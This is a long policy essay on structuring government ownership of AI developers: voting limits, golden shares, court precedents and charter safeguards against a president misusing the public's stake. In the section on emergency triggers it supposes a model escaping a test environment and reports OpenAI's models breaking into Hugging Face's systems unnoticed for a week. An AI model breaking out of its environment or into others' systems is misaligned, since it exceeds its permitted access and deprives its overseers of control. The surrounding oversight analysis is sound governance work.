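Non-voting government shares give the other owners more power. If the government owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares and cannot vote them, an investor who owns a fraction *h* of the company has *h*/(1 − *s*) of the votes. If the government owns half of an AI developer and the founder owns 26%, the founder has 52% of the votes and controls the company. With a 5% government stake, the founder would have only 27.4% of the votes.

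The government can also receive part of a company's profits without owning shares. Palladino describes a condition of CHIPS Act subsidies that required companies receiving more than $150 million to share part of any returns that significantly exceeded their own projections. This condition gave the government no vote, but the Commerce Department could set the terms case by case and waive them in exceptional circumstances. A later administration could offer a waiver as a favor, so a profit-sharing contract for AI companies would be safer with a fixed formula and no waivers.

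### Voting in proportion to other shareholders

A government can also agree to cast its votes by formula on some questions. After the 2008 financial crisis, the U.S. Treasury owned about 27% of the bank Citigroup. It had agreed to use its own judgment only on core questions such as electing directors, changing the charter, approving mergers and issuing large amounts of stock. On everything else, it would split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders split theirs.

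*How Did Treasury Vote Its Citigroup Shares?* (Marron 2010) lists the Treasury's votes at Citigroup's 2010 annual meeting. The Treasury used its judgment to support all 15 of the board's candidates, a plan to pay employees $1.7 billion in stock instead of cash, and a reverse stock split, which combines shares into fewer, more valuable ones. It voted proportionally on executive pay, the choice of accountant and six shareholder proposals, some of them about political activity. The Treasury explained that it did not think it should use its votes as an owner to promote its views on public policy, which it thought Congress and regulators should decide through rules for all companies.

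Proportional voting also spared the Treasury from having to choose between its interests as a shareholder and as the tax collector. Citigroup had a plan to discourage changes of ownership that would reduce the value of its $46 billion in deferred tax assets, which could lower its future tax bills. If the bank kept these assets, the Treasury would gain as a shareholder but lose tax revenue.

The Intel agreement instead requires the Commerce Department to vote with the company's board on most matters. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticizes the deal for "contractually prohibiting meaningful oversight." Both formulas take discretion away from a president, but voting with the board also protects directors whom other shareholders want to remove. Suppose the government owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the other owners cast 60 votes in a contested election, 33 against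 the board and 27 for it. The board loses if the government votes proportionally, but wins 37 to 33 if the government must support it.

Proportional voting can still change the result when a decision needs a majority of all voting shares, as most mergers do in Delaware. Suppose the public owns half of a company, 70% of the private shares vote, and 60% of those favor a merger that the board recommends. The table shows the result under several rules.

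| Rule for the public's half | Part of all voting shares in favor | Does the merger pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The shares carry no vote | 42% | No |
| The shares carry votes, but nobody uses them | 21% | No |
| All the shares vote in proportion to the private votes cast | 51% | Yes |
| All the shares vote with the board | 71% | Yes |

The merger passes under proportional voting because every public share votes, while many private shareholders don't vote. Congress could remove this effect by having the public's shares match the turnout of the private shares. If 30% of the private shares didn't vote, 30% of the public's wouldn't either, and support would fall to 42%, the same as with non-voting shares.

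A proportional rule can also benefit a founder. At Anthropic, whose founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, most of the public's votes would go the founders' way. Congress could require the public's shares to be voted to match only the votes of outside investors. This would give those investors' views more weight without letting a president decide how the public's shares are voted.

### Giving the votes to outside managers

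Congress used a different method for the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement fund for federal employees. The plan holds more than $1 trillion, according to *Sen. Cruz Introduces Bill to Stop Abuse of Federal Retirement Funds*, from Sen. Ted Cruz's office. The U.S. Code bars the plan's board, its executive director and all other government agencies from voting its shares. The employees and members of Congress whose savings are in the fund can't vote them either, so the professional managers who invest the money do.

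The law also requires the plan's stock funds to track broad market indexes, and a companion section of the U.S. Code bars the board, with one exception, from ordering an investment in a specific asset. A president who controlled the board therefore couldn't have it invest in a friend's company or vote out the directors of a critic's company.

The managers are currently BlackRock and State Street. Outside auditors check whether they follow their own voting policies and found no exceptions in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board Members* (2026), published by FRTIB, the board that runs the plan. The audits are evidence that the managers vote consistently, but they don't show whether the policies are good or were written to please a government that also regulates the managers.

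But the law let the board choose which index to follow, and the board postponed a change of index after the White House objected in 2020. A fund for AI shares would need fixed rules for buying and selling them as well as for voting.

In November 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the *Stop TSP ESG Act* (2025), which would add the Thrift Savings Plan's investment managers to the list of those who may not vote its shares. His office says the managers, BlackRock and State Street, have used the plan's shares to promote environmental and diversity policies. As worded, the bill would leave nobody to vote the shares.

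A ban on officials voting the public's shares might matter little for a fund with small holdings in thousands of companies. If the public owned half of OpenAI, though, a similar ban could leave the company unable to hold a valid shareholder meeting. A law that bars officials from voting a large stake should also name someone else to vote it, or make the shares non-voting.

### The promise about General Motors

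In 2009 the U.S. Treasury rescued the carmaker General Motors and took about 60% of its shares. According to the Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2009), the government would vote only on "core governance issues," stay out of daily operations, put no government employees on the board, and sell its shares as soon as practicable. GAO reported that the administration had adopted the same principles for AIG, Citigroup and Chrysler.

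The promise would have been a weak defense against capture because it still let the Treasury vote on core issues, which included choosing the board. The Treasury also had the right to appoint all of GM's first directors except those chosen by the Canadian government and a trust for retirees' health care. The trust was to receive 17.5% of the shares without voting rights, so the Treasury's 60% stake would carry about 73% of the votes, enough to replace the directors at any annual election.

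The administration also got much of what it wanted before the promise applied. In March 2009, when the government was only a lender, it pressed GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. The restructuring plan committed GM to build a small car in an idle American factory and was expected to raise the American-made share of its U.S. sales from about 66% to over 70%. GAO confirms that the Treasury set conditions on where GM and Chrysler made some of their vehicles.

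Conditions like these can protect against a later administration. If officials write the public's demands into the original contract, their successors inherit a list of obligations instead of a general right to make demands. For example, an AI company could agree at the start to let outside experts test its models, and the government's shares could then carry no vote. But nobody can list every danger in advance, and a president who wanted more could still withhold something the company needed.

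The promise about voting also didn't stop informal requests. In June 2009 Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House committee overseeing the financial rescue, asked GM not to close a parts warehouse in his district, and the company agreed to keep it open longer. GM's managers knew that their largest owner depended on Congress for money, which gave them a reason to agree even without a shareholder vote.

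A firm date for selling the shares would limit how many administrations could make such requests. RealClearMarkets' *When the Government Dabbles, Freedom Wobbles* argues for the smallest possible stakes, no control rights and "hard exit dates." The government sold its last GM shares in December 2013. A sale date suits a rescue better than a fund meant to pay citizens for generations. Buyers who know the government must sell can also wait for a lower price.

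### Sharing the gains or overseeing the companies

Limiting the government's voting rights forces a choice between two aims of public ownership. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which mechanisms would redistribute AI's economic gains and which would strengthen public oversight. A non-voting stake can redistribute gains almost as well as a voting one, because the company pays the same dividend on both. Oversight requires the power to block company decisions, and whoever holds that power for the public can also use it on a president's behalf. The table compares the main options.

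| Mechanism | What the public gains financially | What the public can oversee | What a hostile president gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-sharing contract | A part of high profits | Nothing beyond the contract | A reason to favor the company |
| Non-voting shares | Dividends and any rise in value | Almost nothing | A reason to favor the company |
| Shares that always vote proportionally | Dividends and any rise in value | Almost nothing | A reason to favor the company |
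| Votes on core matters only | Dividends and any rise in value | Who sits on the board | The board, if the stake is large enough |
| Golden share with no economic rights | Nothing | A few listed decisions | Something to trade on those decisions |
| Ordinary shares and board seats | Dividends and any rise in value | Anything the board decides | Inside information, and control if the stake is large enough |

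A government could combine non-voting shares with a golden share that carries one narrow veto. The public would then receive the full financial return on its shares, and a president could obstruct the company only on the subject of that veto.

Palladino would consider most of these limits a mistake. She thinks companies run themselves for their shareholders, so if the government supplies money without taking votes and board seats, they will put shareholders ahead of its goals once they have the money. She wants the public involved in a company's main decisions about production and investment. Her argument is strongest for risks that officials can't foresee when they write the contract, which are common in AI. But it depends on later officials using the votes for the public, and she leaves open how the government should define the public interest when it votes.

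Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier would use separate policies to share the gains from AI and to influence how companies develop it. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), published ten days before Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill, they propose taxing AI companies to share the gains, and point to Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centers use. To influence development, they want federal or state governments to build a "public option," a set of models run by public institutions that private companies would have to match or beat.

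They object to shares because a fund that owned half of Nvidia would want the company's value to grow from $5 trillion to $10 trillion as much as any private investor would. Its managers would support chip sales at home and abroad, and the government would have a reason to relax regulation. The two authors suspect that this is why AI billionaires are open to the idea.

They say the Norwegian government's dependence on oil companies has held back climate action. This example also counts against their own plan, because Norway collects much of its oil money through taxes, and a government that depended on a data-center tax would want more data centers too. Still, a tax on every company would give a president less to misuse than a voting stake would.

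The public option has a similar weakness. A president who appointed the managers of a public model could tell them to change its answers without persuading a private board. Users could switch to a private model, though, so the president would not control what everyone used.

Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions built with licensed training data and public supercomputers. They say it is far more transparent than leading private models but doesn't seriously compete with them in performance. A model like that might push companies to explain their training data, but it could not stop one of them from releasing something dangerous.

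### When European courts allow a veto

The public could still keep a veto over the most dangerous decisions, and European law offers a way to judge how narrow it should be. European governments kept golden shares in many of the companies they privatized. On June 4, 2002, the European Court of Justice decided three cases about such powers. It found that Portugal and France had violated the European Union's guarantee of free movement of capital, but Belgium had not.

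The Portuguese law in *Commission v Portugal* limited foreign ownership of some privatized companies and required a minister's permission to buy more than 10% of the voting shares. Portugal said it needed to choose suitable partners for the companies and modernize its economy. The court ruled that a country's general economic and financial interests could not justify these restrictions.

*Commission v France* concerned the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval before their holdings passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and the government could oppose the sale of certain important subsidiaries. The court accepted that France might need to protect its oil supply in a crisis, but found that the minister had too much discretion because investors couldn't tell from the rules when he would refuse.

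Belgium held golden shares in two companies that ran pipelines and supplied gas. Under the rules in *Commission v Belgium*, a minister could oppose a sale or change of use of major pipelines, and government representatives on the boards could ask him to cancel a decision that threatened national energy policy. The companies didn't need his approval in advance. He had to act within strict time limits and give formal reasons, and a court could review his decision.

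The judgments suggest several tests for a veto over an AI company:

- A defined purpose stops an official from using a security veto to protect jobs in a friendly state.
- Objective criteria let the company predict when he may refuse, and make it harder for him to treat a donor's company differently from a rival.
- A time limit prevents him from using silence as a threat.
- Written reasons force him to commit to an explanation that he can't easily change later.
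- Court review gives the company somewhere to go other than back to him.

The judges wanted to protect investors who buy shares across borders, not companies facing a corrupt president. The Belgian case also provides little evidence of how its safeguards would perform under pressure, because nobody had accused the minister of abusing his powers. Still, the tests address the weaknesses that would let an official trade a veto for a favor.

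A later case in Portugal shows why speed matters. In June 2010, Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted for it to sell its stake in a Brazilian phone company to Spain's Telefónica for €7.15 billion, but the government used a golden share to block the sale. Eight days later the European court ruled that the golden share was illegal. It could rule so quickly only because the case had begun more than two years earlier. By the end of July the companies had agreed on a price of €7.5 billion. The veto may have helped the shareholders get that better price, but a company that had to start a new lawsuit would probably have lost its buyer.

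### How American security law differs

The American law that produced the U.S. Steel golden share would fail most of these tests. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* explains that the president must first find that a foreign purchase threatens national security. The statute lists factors to consider, but he may add any others he thinks appropriate, and no court may review his finding.

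Courts can review the terms of the security agreement that follows, but they must accept the president's definition of the threat when they judge whether the terms address it. Courts can also protect a company's right to a fair procedure. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a company with Chinese owners had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the government must tell a company about its action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A company can therefore argue its case to the president, but it cannot have a judge decide whether he is right about the danger.

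The same comment defends the U.S. Steel arrangement partly by arguing that the government can obtain such a share only with the company's consent. But a company is less free to refuse when the president can respond by blocking the whole purchase. American law sets deadlines for reviewing a foreign purchase, but they don't limit a golden share that results from the review, and several of the U.S. Steel vetoes have no end date. Existing security law doesn't supply purposes, criteria and deadlines for golden shares, so Congress would have to write them into any golden share in an AI company.

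### Italy's conditions on a bank merger

Italy shows how a government can use a broad security power for other purposes. After European challenges to its golden shares, Italy passed a law in 2012 that gave the government "golden power" over companies in strategic industries, whether or not it owned shares in them. It later extended the power to banks.

In April 2025 the government used it on UniCredit, a large Italian bank that had offered about €10 billion for a smaller one, Banco BPM. Both banks were Italian, but ministers set conditions in the name of national security. UniCredit would have to:

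- stop almost all its business in Russia within nine months;
- keep lending in Italy at the same level relative to deposits for five years;
- maintain its financing of Italian projects;
- preserve the Italian investments of Anima, an asset manager that belonged to Banco BPM.

The condition on Russia is clearly connected to security during the war in Ukraine. The condition on lending looks more like economic policy, though the government could argue that a country's savings are strategic too. Some members of the governing coalition had also wanted Banco BPM to merge with Monte dei Paschi, a bank the state had rescued, so it was hard to tell whether the government was protecting security or trying to choose Banco BPM's merger partner.

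In July a court in Rome upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima but struck down the one on project finance and part of the one on lending. At about the same time, the European Commission, which enforces EU law, said the conditions might be illegal. UniCredit withdrew its offer on July 22, blaming the uncertainty over the golden power. Similarly, a correct judgment that arrives three months late might be of little use to a company trying to release an AI model before its rivals.

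### Vetoes for stated occasions

A government can also promise to use a broad veto only for certain purposes. In 1914 Britain bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, to secure fuel for the Royal Navy. The government could appoint two directors with the power to veto any decision. The Treasury then wrote to the company that it would use the veto only on matters such as foreign and military policy, a sale of the company, new oil fields, and sales to foreigners that might endanger supplies to the navy. It also promised to interfere as little as possible in ordinary business.

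The undertaking was open to dispute, since a government can connate almost any oil sale to foreign policy, and it was a letter rather than a law. But it gave the company's managers a document to cite when ministers asked for something outside its terms.

During the oil crisis of October 1973, Prime Minister Edward Heath asked BP, in which the government still owned nearly half the shares, to supply Britain ahead of other countries. Daniel Yergin recounts in *The Prize*, his history of the oil industry, that BP's chairman, Eric Drake, asked for the order in writing because other customers might sue BP for breaking its contracts. Heath wouldn't put it in writing, and Drake refused. Heath wasn't seeking a personal favor, and many British voters would have supported him, but the episode still shows that a demand for written instructions can stop a powerful shareholder, at least when the manager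 doesn't depend on the government to keep his job.

In 2017, law professor Saule Omarova proposed a more flexible golden share for large banks. The government would hold it permanently but mostly stay out of management in normal times. If a bank got into serious trouble, the share would give the government more power over how the bank was run. A president could do little with such a share in a healthy company, and officials would not have to negotiate for new powers during a crisis.

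It is hard to define when the share's emergency powers should take effect. AI developers have no measure of danger as widely accepted as the capital measures regulators use for banks, and even bank regulators sometimes notice trouble late. The powers could take effect if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or if a model broke out of a test environment. But OpenAI took a week to realize that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, so a trigger that depended on the company's report could come too late. If the president could declare the emergency, he could activate the powers whenever he wanted. It would be safer to require a finding by outside evaluators he didn't appoint, and to have the powers expire after a few months unless the evaluators renewed the finding.

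### A veto over moving a model abroad

An AI developer might want to copy a model's weights to a foreign data center so that it can serve customers there more quickly. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards, so a government has good reason to care where they go. A broad veto could be a single sentence:

> The company shall not move the weights of any model outside the United States without the written consent of the president.

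A narrow version needs more detail. The numbers below are only examples:

1. **Purpose.** The government may object only to prevent the theft or military misuse of a dangerous model.
2. **Criteria.** The veto covers only models that independent evaluators have found could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and only data centers that fail a published security standard.
3. **Time limit.** The company must give 21 days' notice and may move the weights if it receives no objection in that time.
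4. **Reasons.** An objection must explain in writing which criteria apply, and it may not demand anything unrelated to them. An objection without reasons has no effect.
5. **Review.** A court must decide within 30 days of an appeal whether the evidence supports the objection. If it has not ruled by then, the company may move the weights.
6. **Expiry.** An objection ends after 180 days unless the government issues a new one with current evidence.

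The waiting period departs from the Belgian rules. Under those rules, a minister could object to the sale of a pipeline after it happened, since the pipeline would stay where it was. Once someone has copied a model's weights, no later order can ensure that every copy is deleted, so the government must have time to object before the transfer.

The table tests both versions against a president who wants to misuse them.

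| What the president tries | Under the broad veto | Under the narrow veto |
|---|---|---|
| He delays consent until the company drops a lawsuit | The company must wait for as long as he likes | The company can move the weights after 21 days |
| He blocks one developer but lets a rival move a similar model | He doesn't have to explain the difference | A court can compare the two cases against the same criteria |
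| He demands friendlier chatbot answers in return for consent | He can make the demand privately | The demand is unlawful, though the company must be willing to report it |
| He invents a security threat | He needs no evidence | He can cause a delay of up to 30 days after an appeal, or longer if the court believes him |
| He lets an ally abroad receive a dangerous model | He gives his consent | He doesn't object |

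The narrow veto does not help in the last case, because it limits when a president may refuse a transfer but never requires him to refuse one. Congress could make him publish his reasons for allowing a transfer that the evaluators advised against. It could also let someone else, such as a majority of the evaluators, briefly block the transfer while a court considered it. Either rule would make the decision more visible, but the second would give unelected experts a temporary veto.

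American judges might also defer to a president who said that the evidence was secret. The clause could let a judge examine classified evidence in private, as federal courts already do in some cases. She would still find it hard to reject a warning from the intelligence agencies, so the narrow veto would probably work better against a president who gave no reason or made unrelated demands than against one who had prepared a lie carefully.

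The company could exploit the narrow clause too. It could train a smaller model to imitate the dangerous one and move that model abroad, or keep the weights at home and sell access to foreign customers over the internet. The evaluators could test the smaller model, but remote access would need a separate rule. A broad veto would at least let an honest president stop the company from moving the smaller model before anyone had tested it.

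That advantage matters less because a president can already use export controls against a danger the golden share doesn't cover, as the government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A broad golden share would give him a second way to block the company, with fewer rules about when he could use it.

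## Making the safeguards hard to repeal

A narrow veto protects an AI company only until someone widens it. A president who dislikes a limit on the public's shares can try to change the limit instead of breaking it. His chances of success depend on whether the limit is in a statute, a contract or the company's charter.

| Where the rule is | Who can change it | What happens if the government breaks it |
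|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | A majority of both houses of Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both houses without him | A court can order the government to comply, if somebody has the right to sue |
| Contract | The government and the company, if both agree | The government usually owes damages but doesn't have to keep its promise |
| Company charter | The board and a majority of the voting shares, plus any class of shareholders whose special rights would suffer | A court can declare the vote or decision invalid |
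| U.S. Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | A court can overturn even an act of Congress |

### Why the veto favors presidents

One Congress can't stop the next from repealing its laws. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, report that the Supreme Court treats this rule as an axiom, though they argue against it. If a law on the public's shares required a two-thirds vote for repeal, a later majority could repeal the law and that requirement together. Congress can't even require later laws to mention an old one by name before they change it. According to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Justice Antonin Scalia argued in 2005 that when two statutes plainly conflict, the later one governs whether or not it follows such instructions.

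The president's veto protects a safeguard only if he wants to keep it. Congress then needs 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, assuming everyone votes. A president who wants to misuse the shares won't veto the repeal. If his party controls both houses, it can pass the repeal by simple majority, although the Senate has traditionally required 60 votes to end debate on most bills.

A later Congress would find it much harder to restore the limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in the Federal Trade Commission case that Congress might need a veto-proof supermajority to shrink the agencies the president now controls, because a president would likely veto cuts to his own power. If a court struck down the job protection in Sanders's bill, the president could therefore keep control of half the votes in every large AI company with the support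 of just 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. Any fallback needs to be in the original law, before a president has that control to lose.

A constitutional rule is far more secure than a statute, as Alaska's Permanent Fund shows. In 1976 voters put the fund in the state constitution, which allows the state to use the principal only for investments, but the formula for residents' yearly dividends is in an ordinary statute. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividends. The state supreme court upheld his veto in 2017 because the payments needed a yearly appropriation like other spending. He could not spend the principal, however, because the constitution protected it. A similar amendment to the U.S. Constitution to protect shares in a few companies is very unlikely.

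### What a broken promise costs the government

The government can sign a contract with a company promising not to vote the shares it holds in that company. If a later administration votes them anyway, the company can usually win damages but can't force the government to comply.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators couldn't afford to pay off the depositors of every failing thrift, a kind of bank that specializes in home loans, so they persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. In return, they promised that the buyers could count "supervisory goodwill," the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the value of the identifiable assets, toward their required capital. In 1989 Congress banned this accounting. Regulators then seized and closed two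 of the three thrifts that sued, while the third survived by raising private money.

The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter's main opinion relied on the fact that the thrifts had not asked for an exemption from the new law. He reasoned that the regulators had agreed to bear the cost if the law changed, so making the government pay left Congress free to change it. He acknowledged that the prospect of paying large damages might deter lawmakers from regulating.

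Damages are a poor remedy for capture because they cover only the company's losses. If a president used the public's votes to make a chatbot flatter him, the developer might lose few customers and might even gain federal contracts. Users who got slanted answers would receive nothing, and taxpayers rather than the president would pay any award.

A contract can still deter misuse if it makes the cost clear. Courts don't assume that a government has given up a sovereign power unless the contract states this unmistakably. Souter thought this rule irrelevant to a promise to pay for a change in the law, but three justices in the majority applied it and found the regulators' promise clear enough. A careful contract would satisfy both opinions by expressly requiring the government to pay a stated amount if it votes the shares, even if a later law requires it to vote them.

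A contract can't prevent changes that both parties want. The security agreement behind the U.S. Steel golden share is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the company and the administration have waived any of its terms. The company's charter clause, as reproduced by Techdirt, also exempts from the consent rule any changes "contemplated by Article XII" of that agreement, and outsiders can't read Article XII to see which changes those are.

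The charter may have changed within months. The June 2025 clause listed the vetoes in Article VI, but in November Trump cited his powers under Article IV of a "Sixth Amended" charter. Any changes might have been minor. But Nippon Steel now owns the whole company, so no outside shareholder could object if it and the president agreed to a more important change.

### When the company and the president agree

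A charter gives stronger protection than a contract because a court can declare that an act violating the charter is invalid, without ordering the government to do or pay anything. Any shareholder or director of a Delaware company can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to decide whether an election of directors was valid.

Delaware law gives a class of shareholders, even one with non-voting shares, a separate vote on changes that would harm the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024).

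Delaware's courts read that protection narrowly. In 2022, Fox Corporation and Snap changed their charters to shield their officers from some lawsuits for damages. Holders of non-voting shares argued that they should have had a separate vote because they were losing the power to sue. The state's supreme court rejected this argument in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Justia) because the power to sue belonged to all shareholders and was not a special right of one class. Anyone designing a public stake should therefore write each protection into the charter as a right of the public's own class of shares.

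Even then, a class vote protects whoever holds the shares, here the current administration. It lets a president refuse to give up powers, but it doesn't stop him from gaining new ones. Suppose the public owns non-voting shares in an AI developer whose founder controls 52% of the votes. The president offers the founder a large federal contract if the company gives the public's shares votes and lets the president cast them. The founder's board proposes the change, and his votes pass it. Outside investors lose influence, but they probably don't get a separate vote. The law firm Reed Smith describes an older case in which Delaware's supreme court refused common shareholders a class vote on a change that authorized more Class A shares.

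The consent of a third party would prevent this deal. The company could issue one extra share, which might be called a guardian share, to someone independent of both the founder and the president. The share would carry no profits and no ordinary votes. Its only power would come from a clause such as this one:

> No one may give the public's shares more votes or powers, or change this clause, by amendment, merger, conversion or any other means, without the written consent of the holder of the guardian share.

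The words "merger, conversion or otherwise" are necessary because a company can replace its charter without formally amending it. One company's charter required a two-thirds vote for amendments, but its board wanted to convert it into a Nevada corporation, which under Delaware law took only a majority vote. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. In 2024 Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the two-thirds requirement did not apply to the conversion.

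A guardian share would bind the company and the president, but not Congress, which could pass a law overriding the charter. Delaware's legislature could also change the rules the share depends on, though the state's constitution requires two-thirds of each house to amend its corporation law. Finding a suitable guardian is the harder problem.

### How Canada's provinces guard a pension fund

Canada needs its provinces' consent to amend the law that created the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests more than C$700 billion for the national pension plan. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Pension Plan* (2017), an amendment can't take effect until at least two-thirds of the provinces, with at least two-thirds of their combined population, have agreed. The same rule covers changes to pension benefits, contribution rates and the management of the plan's accounts.

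Seven of the ten provinces must agree to a change, so any four can block it. Ontario can block one alone because it has nearly 40% of the population, while Quebec has too few people to do so. Quebec still counts as one of the ten even though it runs its own pension plan, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca. The population test is stricter than the one in the general rule for amending Canada's constitution, which requires seven provinces with only half the population, according to the Government of Canada's *Act respecting constitutional amendments (regional veto)*.

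The federal cabinet can't avoid the provinces by issuing regulations instead. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act* (1997), a regulation on what the board may invest in needs approval from provincial finance ministers by the same double two-thirds majority. A prime minister who wanted the board to buy shares in a friend's AI company could not simply order it to. Under the Act, the board must also seek the highest return it can without undue risk, and it is not an agent of the government.

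The rule doesn't prevent changes that have wide support. Governments agreed to raise pensions in 2016, and Parliament passed the law that December. The provinces then gave their consent, and the final federal order is dated March 2, 2017, less than three months after the law passed, according to Courthouse Libraries BC's *An Act to amend the Canada Pension Plan*.

But the provinces protect the board's rules better than they protect its directors. The federal cabinet appoints all 12 directors on the finance minister's recommendation. The minister must consult the provinces but doesn't need their consent. Directors serve terms of up to three years, and the cabinet can remove them only for cause. A government that wanted loyal directors could therefore replace the whole board within three years, as terms ended, without changing the law.

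Parliament may also be able to get around the rule, because the list of changes that need provincial consent doesn't include changes to the consent rule itself. A majority might try to repeal that rule first and then rewrite the board's law. It's unclear whether Canadian courts would allow this. They have accepted that a legislature can be subject to rules about how it passes laws, but in 1991 the Supreme Court let Parliament cut payments to some provinces despite an agreement that required their consent to amendments. The political obstacle is clearer, since the government would have to explain to several premiers and their voters why it wanted sole control of their pensions.

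The rule also does not stop a province from leaving. Some politicians in Alberta want a separate pension plan. In June 2026, a member of Parliament from Alberta presented a petition from over 6,000 people asking that a province need the agreement of two-thirds of the others before it can leave (openparliament.ca, 2026). A bill to require this has made little progress.

### Who could refuse consent in the United States

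The provinces are good guardians because they have their own voters, their residents' money is at stake, and the federal government can't dismiss their leaders. American states are the closest equivalent. If a change needed the consent of 34 states, 17 could block it, and each party has usually held at least about that many governorships.

If Congress copied Canada's statute, a later Congress could repeal it. A group of states could instead hold the guardian share in each AI company under an interstate compact, an agreement between states that Congress approves. A president and a founder would then need the states' consent for their deal. If Congress tried to take the share away, the states could at least argue that they were owed compensation, though a share that carries only a veto is hard to price.

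A compact would need clear rules for withdrawal. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Supreme Court let New Jersey leave a compact on policing the port the two states share, over New York's objection, because the agreement didn't address withdrawal. States depend on federal grants, so a president could threaten to withhold money from those that refused consent. The president would have to threaten many states at once, which is one reason to prefer a large group to a single guardian.

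Other guardians each lack something the provinces have. Pension funds that own AI shares might accept any deal that raised the share price. Independent trustees could care more about the public purpose, but they would have no voters to defend them if the White House attacked them. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit have voters, but only two states would have a say. A guardian share could require the consent of two bodies, such as trustees and a group of states. That would make a corrupt deal harder, but it would also make a useful correction easier to block, because either body could refuse.

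### Safeguards that take effect automatically

Even if the rules can't be changed, a president could follow them and still gain control of the votes. The charter can guard against this by changing the public's rights when a stated event occurs. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a share's voting power to depend on facts outside the charter, provided the charter clearly explains how they affect it. In 1994 the state legislature added that these facts include "a determination or action by any person or body." A charter could therefore let a panel of retired judges decide whether the public's shares keep their votes.

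| Device | Who decides that the event has occurred | Who would probably sue |
|---|---|---|
| The votes or vetoes expire on a fixed date | Nobody needs to | The government, if it thinks its powers continue |
| The government must sell by a fixed date | The date is clear, but officials may dispute how and when to sell | Perhaps nobody, unless the law names someone |
| The company may buy the shares back after misuse | The company, unless the charter names an outside body | The government, over the price or the accusation |
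| The shares lose their votes after a stated event | Public records for a dismissal or an empty seat, or an outside body for a secret instruction | Any shareholder or director who disputes an election |

An expiry date reverses the problem Gorsuch described. If the public's votes are permanent, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to take them from an unwilling president. With an expiry date, a majority of either house can end them by not renewing them. Once the votes expire, the company can act without asking permission, and the government has to go to court if it disagrees.

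However, renewal may become routine. Congress renewed the surveillance powers known as Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite long-running objections. An expiry date can also return power to a president. If an administration authorizes an independent manager to vote its shares, that authority lapses after three years under the Delaware Code and the votes go back to the government, unless the document granting it sets a longer period.

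**Compulsory sale.** RealClearMarkets warns that "temporary" government ownership often lasts longer than officials promise, partly because politicians see selling as risky and unpopular. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, says the government's current stakes lack an exit strategy. A law that tells officials to sell "when market conditions permit" leaves them free to wait. A fixed schedule gives them less room to delay and makes it hard to time sales to reward a friend. If OpenAI were listed and the government had to sell a $42.6 billion stake in 16 equal quarterly parts, it would sell about $2.7 billion of shares each quarter at current prices.

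Somebody still has to enforce the schedule for selling the shares. Federal courts usually won't let people sue just because they pay taxes, and a company that benefits from government favor may not want the government to sell. Congress could name someone who may sue, or the charter could remove the voting rights of any shares the government hasn't sold by the deadline.

A right to buy back the government's shares gives the company a way out if a president misuses them. But the company could also accuse an honest government of misuse whenever its votes became inconvenient. A low price would transfer public wealth to private owners, but the company might be unable to pay a high one, and Delaware law restricts buy-backs that would impair a company's capital. If a golden share has no economic value, the company could buy back a valuable veto for almost nothing. An outside body should confirm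 the misuse before any buy-back, and ordinary shares should sell at an average market price. Even then, a chief executive might be too afraid of the president to use the right.

Converting the government's shares to non-voting shares would protect the public's money while removing the votes a president would want. Conversion could happen automatically if the president dismissed a commissioner without stating a cause, if a court struck down the commissioners' job protection, or if the commission went 90 days without a quorum. Anyone can confirm these events from public records. Confirming a secret instruction from the White House would require an investigation, so the charter would have to name investigators whom the president doesn't appoint.

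If the public's shares lost their votes, directors whom the government had already elected would normally keep their seats until the next election. The Delaware Code lets a director submit a resignation that takes effect when a stated event happens, so these directors could submit resignations in advance that take effect if the shares lose their votes. They might withdraw them, though. The Code expressly allows a resignation to be irrevocable if it depends on the director failing to win enough votes for re-election, but that provision doesn't cover shares losing their votes.

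A president who wanted to help a friendly founder could also deliberately trigger the conversion by dismissing one commissioner. I think transferring the votes would usually be safer than destroying them. The shares could follow the votes of outside investors, excluding the founder, until an independent body found that a lawful commission was back in place.

### The case against locks

Making a safeguard harder to repeal also makes it harder for voters to reverse a policy. According to Notice & Comment, Judge Patrick Bumatay of the federal appeals court for the western states argued that provisions making laws difficult to repeal conflict with representative democracy. If voters elect a president and a Congress who promise to use the public's shares to slow down AI, it's hard to explain why an agreement from a decade earlier should stop them.

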